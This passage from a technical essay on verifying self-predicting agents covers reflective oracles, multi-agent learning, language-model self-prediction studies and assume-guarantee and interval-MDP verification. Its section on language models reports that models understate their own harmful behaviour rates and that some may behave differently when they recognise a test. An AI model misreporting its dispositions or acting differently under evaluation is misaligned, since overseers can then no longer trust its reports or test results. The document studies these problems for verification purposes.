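Suppose a forecasting program assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that the relief valve opens with probability 0.9 each minute and that it opens with probability 0.1. After each minute, the program updates by Bayes' rule and publishes the resulting probability of an opening. The controller is the contrarian, and it opens the valve at a tie.

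1. The first forecast is 0.5, so the valve opens.
2. An opening is nine times as likely under the hypothesis of 0.9 as under the other, so the program now gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.9. It publishes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the valve stays shut.
3. The second minute's evidence cancels the first minute's. The forecast returns to 0.5 and the cycle starts again.

The valve opens in every odd minute, but the program never learns this pattern because neither hypothesis allows for alternation. Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. If the program gives even a tiny weight to "the valve opens in odd minutes only", the first forecast rises just above 0.5, so the valve stays shut in minute 1, which refutes the new hypothesis.

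Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two players. If we add Ann's policy to the list that Bob considers possible, Bob's beliefs change, and so does his best policy, which may now be missing from Ann's list. Adding it to her list changes Ann's best policy, and so on. The list of hypotheses must therefore itself be a fixed point that already contains the agents that use it.

### The grain of truth

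In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, see one another's moves and update by Bayes' rule. They proved that if each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict one another and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

A small grain is enough. If Bob gives Ann's real strategy a weight of 1/1000, he gives any sequence of her moves at least 1/1000 of its true probability. His total logarithmic loss over the whole infinite game is then at most about 10 bits more than that of someone who knew her strategy from the start.

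The hard part is to find a set of strategies that meets the condition for everyone at once. Wyeth and colleagues define it for a set P of strategies and a set G of games. For every game in G and every choice of strategies from P,

- each player's beliefs must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality, and
- some best reply to those beliefs must itself be in P.

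Small sets can satisfy this. A single Nash equilibrium does so trivially, because each player knows what the others will do. Kalai and Lehrer gave a better example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in their set cooperates until a certain round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who expects defection in round 20 may do best to defect from round 19, and that strategy is also in the set. However, the set works only for this game.

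Rich sets fail for different reasons. The set of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy positive weight. The set of computable strategies is countable, but a best reply to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable, so it falls outside the set. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class that works.

### A class that contains its own best replies

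P is the class of all strategies that programs can carry out using one fixed reflective oracle, a randomizing device that answers questions about programs that call it. The proof that P works has three parts.

No program can list exactly the ordinary programs that always produce an action, because doing so would require determining which ones halt. The oracle solves this by assigning the missing probability to actions whenever a program might not halt. Every program then yields a strategy, so a list of all programs is also a list of P.

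**Predicting the strategies.** A player needs a predictor ζ that gives some weight to everything on the list. To predict the next action, ζ has to divide the average probability of the longer history by that of the history so far. The weights may be known only through approximations from below, and a ratio of two such approximations need not be one itself. The construction therefore uses a program Q that obtains its own code and gets the denominator by querying the oracle about Q. The resulting ζ is in P, and for every strategy π in P there is a positive weight w such that

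ζ(h) ≥ w · π(h) for every history h.

This property is called dominance.

A player with the oracle can approximate the value of each action to any precision, but no approximation can show that two values are exactly equal. The player therefore compares two actions with a single query, like the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues designed. Comparing actions this way makes the best reply to the prediction ζ another member of P.

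Theorem 21 combines this class with Kalai and Lehrer's result. Suppose the players repeat a computable game whose payoffs they know, and each plays a best reply to the belief that the others follow ζ. Then for every ε > 0 there is, with probability 1, a time after which their play is within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability. The randomness again comes from the oracle's answers at ties.

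The theorem gives a verifier no deadline, and it covers only the play that actually occurs, so the players' forecasts for an emergency that practically never arises can stay wrong.

### Two impossibility results

The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that no class of strategies can have all of the following properties in games such as Matching Pennies:

- The players learn to predict one another.
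- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every randomizing strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability. This property is called purity.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class lacks purity, and show this with a diagonal argument. One strategy works through the list of programs. In round t, it asks the oracle whether program t is likely to choose action 1, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some program on the list, say number 50. In round 50, the diagonal strategy never takes that program's action, so no deterministic strategy in the class can match it in every round.

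Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. Suppose nature adds a small random real number to each player's payoffs. A rational player randomizes only if two actions have exactly the same value, which now has probability zero, so the players stop randomizing. In Matching Pennies, a player who learned to predict a deterministic opponent would exploit it, so the players cannot both learn to predict each other and play rationally.

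Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, which excludes arbitrary real perturbations. They add that the oracle can complete programs that never halt in enough different ways to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

The reply protects the theorem, but it depends on whether the oracle or the perturbation comes first. If the players already have their oracle when nature draws the perturbation, then with probability 1 no program using that oracle can compute the new payoffs, so the theorem doesn't cover the game. If the oracle is chosen after the perturbation, a suitable one should exist for each perturbed game, because any probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle. But someone would have to fit the oracle to the exact payoffs.

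The boiler game illustrates the difference. The valve is indifferent when the burner lowers the flame with probability 0.5. If the valve's controller gains an extra 0.01 for opening, the indifference point rises to 0.505. An oracle fitted to the new payoffs can shift the burner's probability to 0.505, and the valve keeps randomizing. A controller that keeps its old forecast of 0.5 opens the valve every time.

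A rounding error can break a tie between payoffs in a digital controller, which has no reflective oracle to restore it. Foster and Young's argument is therefore probably the better guide to real machines that randomize only at ties, even though these machines store payoffs as fractions and not as arbitrary real numbers. The damped controller, which randomizes at every forecast, avoids the problem because a small change in payoffs need not change its odds much.

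### Agents that learn to predict themselves

So far the players have known the rules of the game. If they don't, a Bayesian player may never learn them, because it may consider exploration too dangerous. For example, a controller that suspects opening the valve would wreck the boiler may never open it.

Theorem 24 covers unknown games, including games that never repeat, and the players don't need to know at first that other players exist. It does require strategies whose expected shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every environment of the class. Thompson sampling meets this requirement. The player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts on it for a stretch of time, and then draws again. The convergence proof relies on this exploration, but it would be undesirable on a boiler because the controller sometimes spends a whole stretch acting on an unlikely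 hypothesis.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply their class to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy. It has one model of its environment and another, ζ, of its own future actions. Its only planning is to calculate, at each step, how well each action would turn out if it behaved afterwards as ζ predicts. It then takes the best action.

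Catt and colleagues assumed that ζ covers the resulting policy, but they didn't construct a class for which this is true. Theorem 31 gives such a class, in which policies and environments use the same oracle. Since ζ dominates the agent's real policy, ζ's forecasts of the agent's actions approach the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs, so this idealized agent does learn to predict itself consistently. It is less clear whether the agent also learns to act optimally, because that proof requires a further condition on histories the agent would not itself produce, and nobody has shown that any pair of classes satisfies it.

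All of this depends on the shared oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate players but more sensible for one agent that models both itself and its surroundings.

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them in one predictor ρ, whose hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. By their Theorem 3.11, if ρ dominates the true universe, then with probability 1 its predictions of the whole future converge to the true probabilities, so that the greatest error over all events, including the agent's own actions, tends to zero.

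The proof takes one line because it applies a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The dominance condition is difficult because the true universe contains the agent, whose plans depend on ρ, so changing the starting weights of ρ also changes the universe that ρ has to dominate. This is the same fixed-point problem that the reflective universal inductor is meant to solve.

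One version of the agent plans a single step ahead and uses ρ to predict the rest of its behaviour. As ρ learns that at every step the agent improves on the predicted policy, ρ begins to predict these improvements too. If the self-model has already learned k-step planning, planning k steps ahead on top of it amounts to planning 2k steps ahead.

The agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, a controller that wrongly believes opening a valve would wreck the boiler keeps the valve shut and correctly predicts that it will. Its self-prediction is consistent even though keeping the valve shut may cause the boiler to burst.

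### Forecasts that settle into an interval

A verifier may need only part of a forecast. For example, a specification might require the valve to open with probability at least 0.99 whenever the pressure is high, without mentioning the weather or the demand for steam. Kusum proves in a fellowship report that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn such a partial rule even if no program could generate the rest of the data.

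Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which averages over all computable hypotheses, can fail at this. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it. They chose the other bits using the predictor's forecasts, and the predictor gave the repeated bits too little probability infinitely often.

Kusum's theorem concerns a rule that gives, for each history, a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1. The limits must be computable, and the true probabilities must lie within them. Let b be the length in bits of the shortest description of the limits, plus a constant that depends on the predictor. The proof compares two forecasters.

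1. The second forecaster copies the first, but moves any forecast outside the limits to the nearest limit.
2. A program can compute the second forecaster from the first, so the first dominates it. On any sequence, the second forecaster's total advantage in logarithmic loss is therefore at most b ln 2.
3. Each time the first forecaster is a distance d outside the limits, the second has an expected advantage of at least 2d².
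4. The expected sum of all the d² is therefore at most b ln 2 / 2. Each forecast more than ε outside the limits uses up more than ε² of this sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most b ln 2 / (2ε²).

If b is 100, the bound over the infinite future is about 3,466 violations when ε is 0.1 and about 347,000 when ε is 0.01. The forecasts approach the limits with probability 1, but the theorem doesn't limit when the last violation can occur. If the rule restricts the forecast only when the pressure is high, and that happens once a year, the bound allows bad forecasts for thousands of years.

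Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. If the predictor keeps giving forecasts within some range, the share of those occasions on which the event happens gets arbitrarily close to that range. Forecasts near the ends of the range count for less. The result holds even if a deterministic contrarian reads the forecasts. In that case the forecasts would tend to 0.5, like the prices in logical induction.

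But calibration is a weaker condition than a small residual. In each minute, the forecast is about 0.5 and the contrarian's response to it is 0 or 1, so the residual stays near 0.5 forever even though the forecasts are calibrated.

### What language models know about their own behaviour

None of these ideal predictors can run on a real computer, but a language model can predict its own behavior in words. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare these predictions with what the models do.

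In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models from six laboratories on nine behavioural evaluations. The twelve entries count three frontier models twice, once with reasoning and once without. One evaluation measures, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then calculated the correlation r between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A perfect predictor would score close to 1, falling short only because of measurement noise.

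A high correlation wouldn't prove self-knowledge, since a model could score well by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared fifteen prediction methods, some of which never mention the model itself. These are their averages for eight of them:

| Source of the prediction | r |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
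| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's self-prediction after seeing its own record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model's prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's self-prediction after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions of themselves from the exact questions, averaged | 0.35 |
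| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Giving models more information improved their predictions of their own behaviour, but the predictions were barely specific to the model making them. After models saw the exact questions, their answers correlated with their own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Similarity between the models doesn't explain this small gap, because by the researchers' rough estimate, the share of reliable variation specific to each model ranged from 4% on one evaluation to 97% on others. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models, although a small improvement is possible given the uncertainty.

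Asking models about themselves biased their answers. Where a high rate is harmful, they gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent, so a verifier who relied on self-reports would tend to underestimate the danger.

Other work points the same way:

- Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, designed a questionnaire around habits of language models, such as refusing too often, to avoid borrowing human personality traits. He compared the answers with 2,500 samples of behaviour rated by people and by other models. Self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.
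- *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived test scenarios directly from the questionnaire statements and still found that self-reports predict behaviour poorly. Some mismatches may be harmless. A model might say that it recommends putting other people's views first, and rightly advise against it where those views are harmful.
- *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models personas, such as an agreeable one. The personas changed what the models reported about themselves, but did not consistently change their behaviour.

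*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that people's answers to hypothetical moral problems also differ from what they do in reality, and that the difference grows as they get less context.

Researchers disagree about whether models have any special access to themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one group's finding that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained to predict those same answers. Another group attributed such results to similarity, since a model is more like itself than like any other model. For verification, this dispute matters less than the size of the prediction error, because an accurate forecast is useful whatever its source.

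### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem.

In the terms used for the valve, the record is a forecast x, and the trained model's behaviour is F(x). One could measure the behaviour again, train on the new record, and repeat. If each round's change in behaviour were smaller than the last by some fixed factor, the process would converge, as with the damped controller. If training made the model react against its record, its behaviour could alternate like the contrarian's. The gains were also narrow. Training on rates for whole groups of questions didn't help a model that saw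 the exact questions, and the gains didn't transfer broadly between evaluations.

Blandfort and Pawar's other experiments tested private predictions, in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense: the model made a forecast in one session and acted in another, where it couldn't see the forecast. A self-model in a safety proof has to hold when the agent can see the forecast, and the results can differ. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that, with a sufficiently detailed questionnaire, self-reports matched behaviour in the same session about as well as people's intentions match their actions. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but remained for tests of implicit bias and honesty. On sycophancy, the model may have been acting like the conformer, following its own statement while it could still see it.

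### What a residual test would measure

Correlation is also the wrong statistic here. If a model predicts rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the true rates are 40%, 50% and 60%, then r is 1, but every forecast is 30 percentage points too low. A direct test would give the agent a forecast x through the channel it uses in deployment, let it act many times, and compare x with the observed frequency.

The tester should also try forecasts near x. A contrarian that tosses a fair coin at a tie passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.51. The damped controller's response would change gradually with the forecast, so a small residual would mean the fixed point is nearby.

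Even a single rate can take a long time to measure. Suppose again that the probability of the valve staying shut for ten minutes in a row must be at most 0.001. If the valve opens independently each minute, its probability of opening must be at least 0.4988. After 1,000 trials with 500 openings, the 95% margin of error is about 0.03, so the true rate could be 0.47. At that rate, the probability of ten shut minutes is 0.0017, which violates the specification. To narrow the margin enough to exclude rates below 0.4988, the tester would need about 680,000 trials, or more than 15 months at one trial a minute. The tester would also have to use those trials to confirm that the minutes are independent.

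Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If 10,000 independent trials produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

These figures assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in service. Suppose the agent always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 requests. A test of 1,000 typical requests has a 99% chance of including none of that kind, but the agent will fail about ten times in a million requests. If a software update or a new group of users makes such requests common, the old test no longer bounds the failure rate. An adversary who finds one such request can also send it repeatedly.

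An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, some frontier models almost never misbehaved on the evaluations that had them act as agents. The researchers could not tell whether this was the models' usual behaviour or a response to being tested.

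## Replacing the fixed point with an assumption that can be checked

A safety proof needs limits on what the agent will do, but it rarely needs the agent's forecast to be exactly true. A verifier can often get these limits from an assumption an engineer can check in the code. The verifier can fix the forecast the agent will read, bound the agent's response to every forecast, make the agent react only to the past, or describe the agent by a set of probabilities.

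The boiler is again the test case. Its specification allows a probability of at most 0.001 that the relief valve stays shut throughout a given ten minutes. If the minutes are independent, the valve must open with probability at least 0.4988 in each.

### A certificate for one forecast

Suppose the forecasting program always publishes the same number, x₀. Then the verifier only needs to know F at x₀. If F(x₀) is within e of x₀, the forecast is accurate to within e. An exact fixed point need not be nearby, or exist at all, because the agent never reads any other forecast.

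For the damped controller, F(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, a forecast of 0.5001 makes the valve open with probability 0.49992, so the residual is below 0.0002. The verifier subtracts 0.0002 from the forecast and assumes only that the valve opens with probability at least 0.4999. The probability that the valve stays shut for ten minutes in a row is then at most 0.00098, which is within the limit.

Measuring F(x₀) to within 0.0002 with 95% confidence would take about 24 million trials, but the verifier may be able to calculate it from the code instead. If the controller compares a 32-bit random number with a threshold calculated from x₀, simple arithmetic gives F(x₀), provided the random number generator works. If the controller is a neural network, the verifier can query the network itself. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes COOL-MC, a tool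 that builds its model this way. It starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action in every state it reaches, and adds only the states that action can lead to. If x₀ is part of the state, every query includes the forecast.

Language models choose each word at random according to its probability, so a single query is not enough to check their behavior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) handles sequence-generating networks by reading the probability of each next token. It follows the likelier continuations, drops those below a threshold, and proves a bound on the resulting error.

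If the contrarian controller always opens the valve at a tie, it cannot get the certificate. The residual for a forecast x is then 1 − x when x is at most 0.5, and x when it is higher. The residual is always at least 0.5, so no forecast is even roughly true.

That controller can still be safe. If x₀ is 0.4, it opens the valve every minute, and the boiler meets its specification even though the forecast is wrong by 0.6. The verifier can use F(x₀) as the self-model and ignore the residual. The residual matters when something else in the world model relies on the forecast, such as a burner that cuts its flame when the valve is likely to open.

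The certificate also covers only one number. Since the contrarian's response at 0.51 is nothing like its response at 0.5, the verifier has to show that the forecasting program never publishes any other number, even after a restart or a rounding error.

### Bounding the response to every forecast

If the forecast may vary, the verifier can calculate the range of F over all forecasts. The damped controller's response falls steadily as the forecast rises, so the two extreme forecasts give the two extreme responses, and F maps the interval [0, 1] to [0.1, 0.9]. This bound holds for any forecast the controller reads, even one that is false, out of date or from a rival service.

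Applying F again gives [0.18, 0.82], and applying it a third time gives [0.244, 0.756]. Each round multiplies the width by 0.8, and after 28 rounds the lower end is above 0.4988. These later bounds also assume that the forecast is accurate. An accurate forecast equals the behaviour that follows it, so it must lie in [0.1, 0.9], and the behaviour must then lie in [0.18, 0.82]. A false forecast of 1 makes the valve open with probability 0.1, which is outside the second bound.

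The first bound alone is too weak for the boiler. If the valve opens with probability 0.1 each minute, it stays shut for ten minutes with probability 0.35. An engineer can improve on this by preventing the forecasting program from publishing any number above 0.5. The damped controller then opens the valve with probability at least 0.5 each minute, so the probability of ten shut minutes is at most 0.00098. One line of code can enforce the limit, and the boiler then meets its specification even if every forecast is wrong.

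For the contrarian and the conformer, the interval stays at [0, 1] no matter how many times we apply F, because each of them fully opens the valve at some forecasts and keeps it shut at others. The bound is correct, but it doesn't help, because the verifier would still have to prove the boiler safe for every possible pattern of openings.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with recurrent networks, whose behaviour depends on a hidden memory. Verification tools that bound the possible contents of this memory too coarsely can give very pessimistic results or none. Marzari and Marchesini instead sample the hidden states that arise under the trained policy and estimate how often the policy misbehaves, with statistical limits on the error. Their estimates are tighter,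 but a high-confidence estimate is a weaker guarantee than a bound on everything the network can do.

### Abstract interpretation

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general method for bounding what a program can do. An analyser runs the program on descriptions of sets, such as intervals, instead of single values. For each instruction, it calculates a set that includes every result the instruction could produce. Where two branches of the program meet, it takes a set that covers both. The final description therefore includes everything the program can do, and possibly some things it can't.

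Loops need more care because the number of times they will run isn't known during the analysis. Suppose an engineer gives the contrarian a counter, n, which records how many minutes in a row the valve has been shut. Whenever n is 9, the valve opens regardless of the forecast. The analyser treats the forecast as unknown.

1. The boiler starts with n = 0, so the interval is [0, 0].
2. In the first minute the valve may open, which leaves n at 0, or stay shut, which raises n to 1. The interval [0, 1] covers both.
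3. Each further pass through the loop raises the upper end by one, until the interval is [0, 9].
4. From n = 9 the valve must open, which resets n to 0. Another pass therefore gives [0, 9] again, and the analysis stops.

So the valve never stays shut for ten minutes. The proof works for any forecast, and it would also work for the conformer. If the limit were nine million instead of nine, the analyser could avoid making nine million passes by guessing a wide interval and checking that one more pass stays inside it. The Cousots called this guessing step widening.

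### Least fixed points and Kakutani's

The counter's interval [0, 9] is also a fixed point, but it is much easier to work with than a consistent forecast. Let G map a set of counter values to a new set that contains the starting value and every value reachable in one step from the old set. G preserves order, meaning that adding values to the old set never removes values from the new one.

A theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski covers such maps. An order-preserving map on a complete lattice always has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The subsets of any set form one, with "is contained in" as the order. For subsets, the theorem also gives a formula:

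least fixed point of G = the intersection of all sets X with G(X) ⊆ X.

The least fixed point is the set of all values the counter can ever have. By the formula, any set X that passes the test G(X) ⊆ X contains all those values. A verifier can therefore guess a set and check it once instead of finding the least fixed point. The check fails if the guess omits any of those values. A guess that is too large may pass, and it then gives a correct but loose bound.

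This test doesn't carry over to Kakutani's fixed points. The contrarian's response goes down when the forecast goes up, so its map doesn't preserve the order of forecasts. The conformer's map does, and its least fixed point is 0, but nothing in the boiler makes the conformer start from the lowest forecast. The least fixed point describes the counter because the counter starts at 0 and takes one step at a time. Passing the test also proves less about forecasts. For example, the conformer maps the interval [0, 0.4] into itself, but two of its three fixed points, 0.5 and 1, are outside that interval.

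Interval bounds avoid the problem by replacing single forecasts with sets of forecasts. If one set of forecasts contains another, the responses to the first include all the responses to the second, even for the contrarian. The map on sets therefore preserves order, although the map on forecasts does not. Every interval in the sequence that starts from [0, 1] contains all of F's fixed points. However, the bounds can be imprecise. The damped controller's intervals close in on 0.5, while the contrarian's stay at [0, 1].

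### Relying only on the past

The equation x = F(x) is circular because the forecast and the behaviour concern the same minute. Engineers face the same circularity when two components depend on each other. Suppose the boiler's pump is guaranteed to supply water if the burner keeps its flame at a safe level, and the burner is guaranteed to keep a safe flame if the pump supplies water. Both may work, but both may also fail, because each guarantee applies only if the other component works.

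A delay of one minute removes the circularity. Suppose each component does its job in minute n + 1 if the other did its job in minute n, and both do their jobs in minute 1. Then both do their jobs in minute 2, therefore in minute 3, and by induction in every minute after that.

Computer scientists call this style of proof assume-guarantee reasoning. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. Under the simplest rule, if M₂ satisfies A on its own and ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ holds, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. The paper points out that this rule does not support circular reasoning, so it can't be used for the pump and the burner.

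Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a rule that allows such circles in 1981. In the 1990s Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport gave a general version, in which each component must keep its promise for at least one step longer than its surroundings keep theirs. For two components with promises P and Q, the verifier proves that

- if Q has held through minute n, then P holds through minute n + 1, and
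- if P has held through minute n, then Q holds through minute n + 1.

It may then conclude that P and Q hold forever. The two conditions also cover the start, because for n = 0 they require both promises to hold unconditionally in minute 1.

Some machines have the delay built in. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) applies the method to generalized Moore machines, whose output depends only on their current state. If the state is safe, the output is acceptable, and if the input is also acceptable, the next state is safe. An input can affect the output only from the next step onwards, so two Moore machines can use each other's outputs as inputs without circular dependence within a single step.

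An engineer can apply the rule to the valve by replacing the forecast with a record of what the valve did in the previous minute. The contrarian then opens the valve after every shut minute and shuts it after every open one, so the valve is open every second minute. This meets the specification, and the verifier can prove it without a fixed-point theorem. The conformer repeats its last action forever. It is safe if it starts with the valve open, but if a power cut resets the record to "shut", the valve never opens again.

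This procedure can therefore fail because of a wrong start or a missing delay. If the burner reads the pump's command before the pump has acted on it, both may again give 0. Unreliable parts also weaken the conclusion. If each component meets its guarantee with probability 0.9999 in any minute, provided the other did so in the previous minute, the probability that both last a day is only about 0.75. After the first failure, neither component has to meet its guarantee again.

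### Safety and liveness

The circular rule works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, because any violation of such a property has a first moment. Suppose the pump or the burner violates its guarantee, and consider the first minute in which either does. Both met their guarantees in every earlier minute, so by the two conditions both also meet them in this minute, which is a contradiction.

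A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and it has no first moment of failure. For example, a valve that must eventually open may still do so however long it has stayed shut. Suppose two controllers each promise to open their valve eventually if the other valve eventually opens. If both valves stay shut forever, neither controller has broken its promise. The same is true with a delay, because if each controller promised to open its valve one minute after the other valve opens, both could still keep their promises by doing nothing.

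Liveness proofs therefore need a different argument. *Concerto Grosso for Sessions* (2023) explains that safety proofs usually rest on invariance, and liveness proofs on well-foundedness. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. A well-founded argument uses a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever, such as the number of minutes left until the valve has to open.

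*Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces how researchers extended the rules. Eugene Stark proposed a rule for liveness properties that don't depend on one another in a circle, and Kenneth McMillan later introduced one for those that do. McMillan's rule restores the induction by letting a promise about one moment rely only on promises about earlier moments. The two controllers that wait for each other don't meet this requirement, because each relies on something the other may do at any time in the future.

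Adding a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. If "the valve opens within ten minutes" is violated, the violation happens at a definite moment, so the circular rule applies.

### A set of probabilities as the self-model

These rules treat a promise as either kept or broken, but the boiler's specification is about probabilities. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) extends the one-way rule to them. Let B be the boiler, C the real controller, A a simplified controller and φ the specification:

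if B ∥ A satisfies φ, and C ⪯ A, then B ∥ C satisfies φ.

Here ∥ joins two components, and C ⪯ A means that A can match every probabilistic step that C takes. The rule covers a limited class of safety properties. A is the self-model, and it doesn't have to be a fixed point.

A may be a set of probability distributions. Kusum notes that when there are only two outcomes, such as a valve being open or shut, every closed convex set of distributions is an interval of probabilities. Kusum's theorem describes forecasts that approach such an interval.

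An interval Markov decision process is a world model that uses such sets. An ordinary Markov decision process lists a system's states, the available actions, and the probability of each next state. The interval version gives only a lower and an upper limit for each probability. The verifier calculates the worst result that any choice of probabilities within these limits can produce.

Suppose the controller opens the valve each minute with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, as the damped controller does for forecasts up to 0.5. Let an opponent who wants the valve to stay shut pick that probability each minute, taking the past into account. The opponent's best choice is always 0.5, so the probability of ten shut minutes is again at most 0.00098. Because the opponent's choices can depend on the past, this bound doesn't require the minutes to be independent.

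The limits must hold whatever has happened before. The faulty random number generator that repeats its first bit forever violates them, because after the first minute the probability is 0 or 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model give each person a set of possible behaviours, because people are too complex for a model that is both accurate and easy to understand. The verifier must then check the specification for every behaviour in the set. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) applied the idea to the agent. They built interval Markov decision processes, partly using abstract interpretation, for neural policies that choose actions at random, and obtained probabilistic guarantees on the policies' behaviour.

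### How tight the bounds are

A model that uses sets of transition distributions is useful only if the sets are small. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) call an abstraction sound if every true transition distribution belongs to the model's set, and they measure how much precision a model loses by using intervals.

One of their examples shows how this loss arises. Random noise falls into one of five equally likely ranges, and one range always takes the system to region 5 or region 6, so the two regions together have a probability of at least 1/5. But the verifier can't determine which of the two the system will enter, so the lower limit for each is 0. An interval model therefore lets the opponent give both regions probability 0 at once, which can never happen in the real system.

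Gracia and Lahijanian use a set-valued model instead. It gives the pair of regions a probability of exactly 1/5 for that range of noise and lets the opponent choose only between the two. The worst-case probability of success is then

Σ P(c) · (the smallest v(s) among the regions s that c can lead to),

where the sum runs over the noise ranges c, P(c) is the probability of c, and v(s) is the worst-case probability of success from region s. A computer evaluates this by looking up minimums, without solving an optimization problem at each step.

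The benchmarks require a system to reach a goal or stay within limits. For each starting region, the analysis gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success, and the table shows the average gap between them.

| System | States | Noise ranges | Gap, interval model | Gap, set-valued model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in two dimensions | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| Vehicle with position and heading | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.558 |
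| Vehicle with position and heading | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 0.260 |
| Heating in four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 |

A controller can work well even when the gap is wide. In the second row, the interval model guaranteed an average success probability of only 0.048 from 100 randomly chosen starting regions, but its controller succeeded in 87% of simulated runs. The set-valued model guaranteed 0.411, and its controller succeeded in 91%.

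Gracia and Lahijanian assume that the verifier knows how the system moves and how the noise is distributed. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues estimate both from samples.

1. They divide the possible states into regions and sample many transitions from each.
2. They enlarge the end point of each transition into a box. Its size depends on a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how much the next state can change when the present state changes. The box therefore contains the point that any other state in the region would have reached with the same noise.
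3. They count the boxes that lie wholly inside each destination region, which gives a lower limit on its probability, and the boxes that touch it, which gives an upper limit. Both limits include a statistical margin.
4. They do this separately for each coordinate, such as position or speed, so that the computer doesn't have to store a probability for every combination.

The next table compares their guaranteed probabilities of reaching the goal with those from an earlier method that stores every combination.

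| System | Regions | Samples per region and action | Earlier method | Nazeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 125,000 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 26.80% |
| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 125,000 | 25,000 | 86.06% | 92.19% |
| Robot with four coordinates | 810,000 | 1,000 | out of memory | 50.15% |
| Robot with four coordinates | 810,000 | 25,000 | out of memory | 86.84% |

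The robot's model took up 3.4 gigabytes instead of 80.2, and a personal computer built the largest version in about two and a quarter hours. With nine actions in each region, that version used about 180 billion simulated transitions, far more than anyone could collect from a real boiler. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence if the noise in each coordinate is independent and the Lipschitz constants are correct.

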